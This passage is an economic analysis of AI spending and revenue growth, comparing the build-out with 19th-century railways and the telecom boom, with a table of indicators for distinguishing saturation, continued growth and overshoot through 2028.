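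If AI spending keeps growing by 70% a year and the American economy by 5% before adjusting for inflation, AI will pass the railways' share of the economy in less than two years. Spending can't stay on this exponential curve much beyond 2028 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Some slowdown is therefore nearly certain, and it would not by itself mean that AI had fallen short of expectations.

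The whole market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. That is about a fifth of capital spending. British railways in 1847 also spent about five times their revenue, but their revenue was growing by less than 20% a year, while AI revenue was recently growing nearly fivefold a year. At that pace, AI revenue would match today's spending in about a year, while at 50% a year it would take four years. Whether the AI build-out pays off therefore depends on how fast revenue grows, and Anthropic's three quarters of data are too few to settle that.

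### What to watch through 2028

| Series | Saturation | Continued growth | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Growth fades even after successful new models | Over $300 billion a year by August 2027 | Still growing, but too slowly to cover commitments |
| Capital spending | Levels off | Over $1 trillion in 2027 and higher in 2028 | Falls by a third or more within two years |
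| Price of short-term computing | Close to the price in long contracts | Above it | Far below it |
| Use of AI | Levels off | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

The revenue threshold comes from You and Bye. They argue that if the two developers pass it, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if the models stop improving in August 2027. The other entries follow from how the curves behaved in earlier technologies.

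The price of renting computing power short-term is probably the best early sign, because it can change within weeks, while companies take years to finish or cancel a data center. It also helps distinguish overshoot from saturation, since capital spending could fall in either case. One bad quarter of revenue is weaker evidence, especially at a single company that has just released an unpopular model.

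If AI spending crashes, it may recover sooner than railway or telecom spending did. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Unused track and fiber stayed available for decades, but idle AI chips soon wear out or become obsolete, so a glut would shrink much faster.
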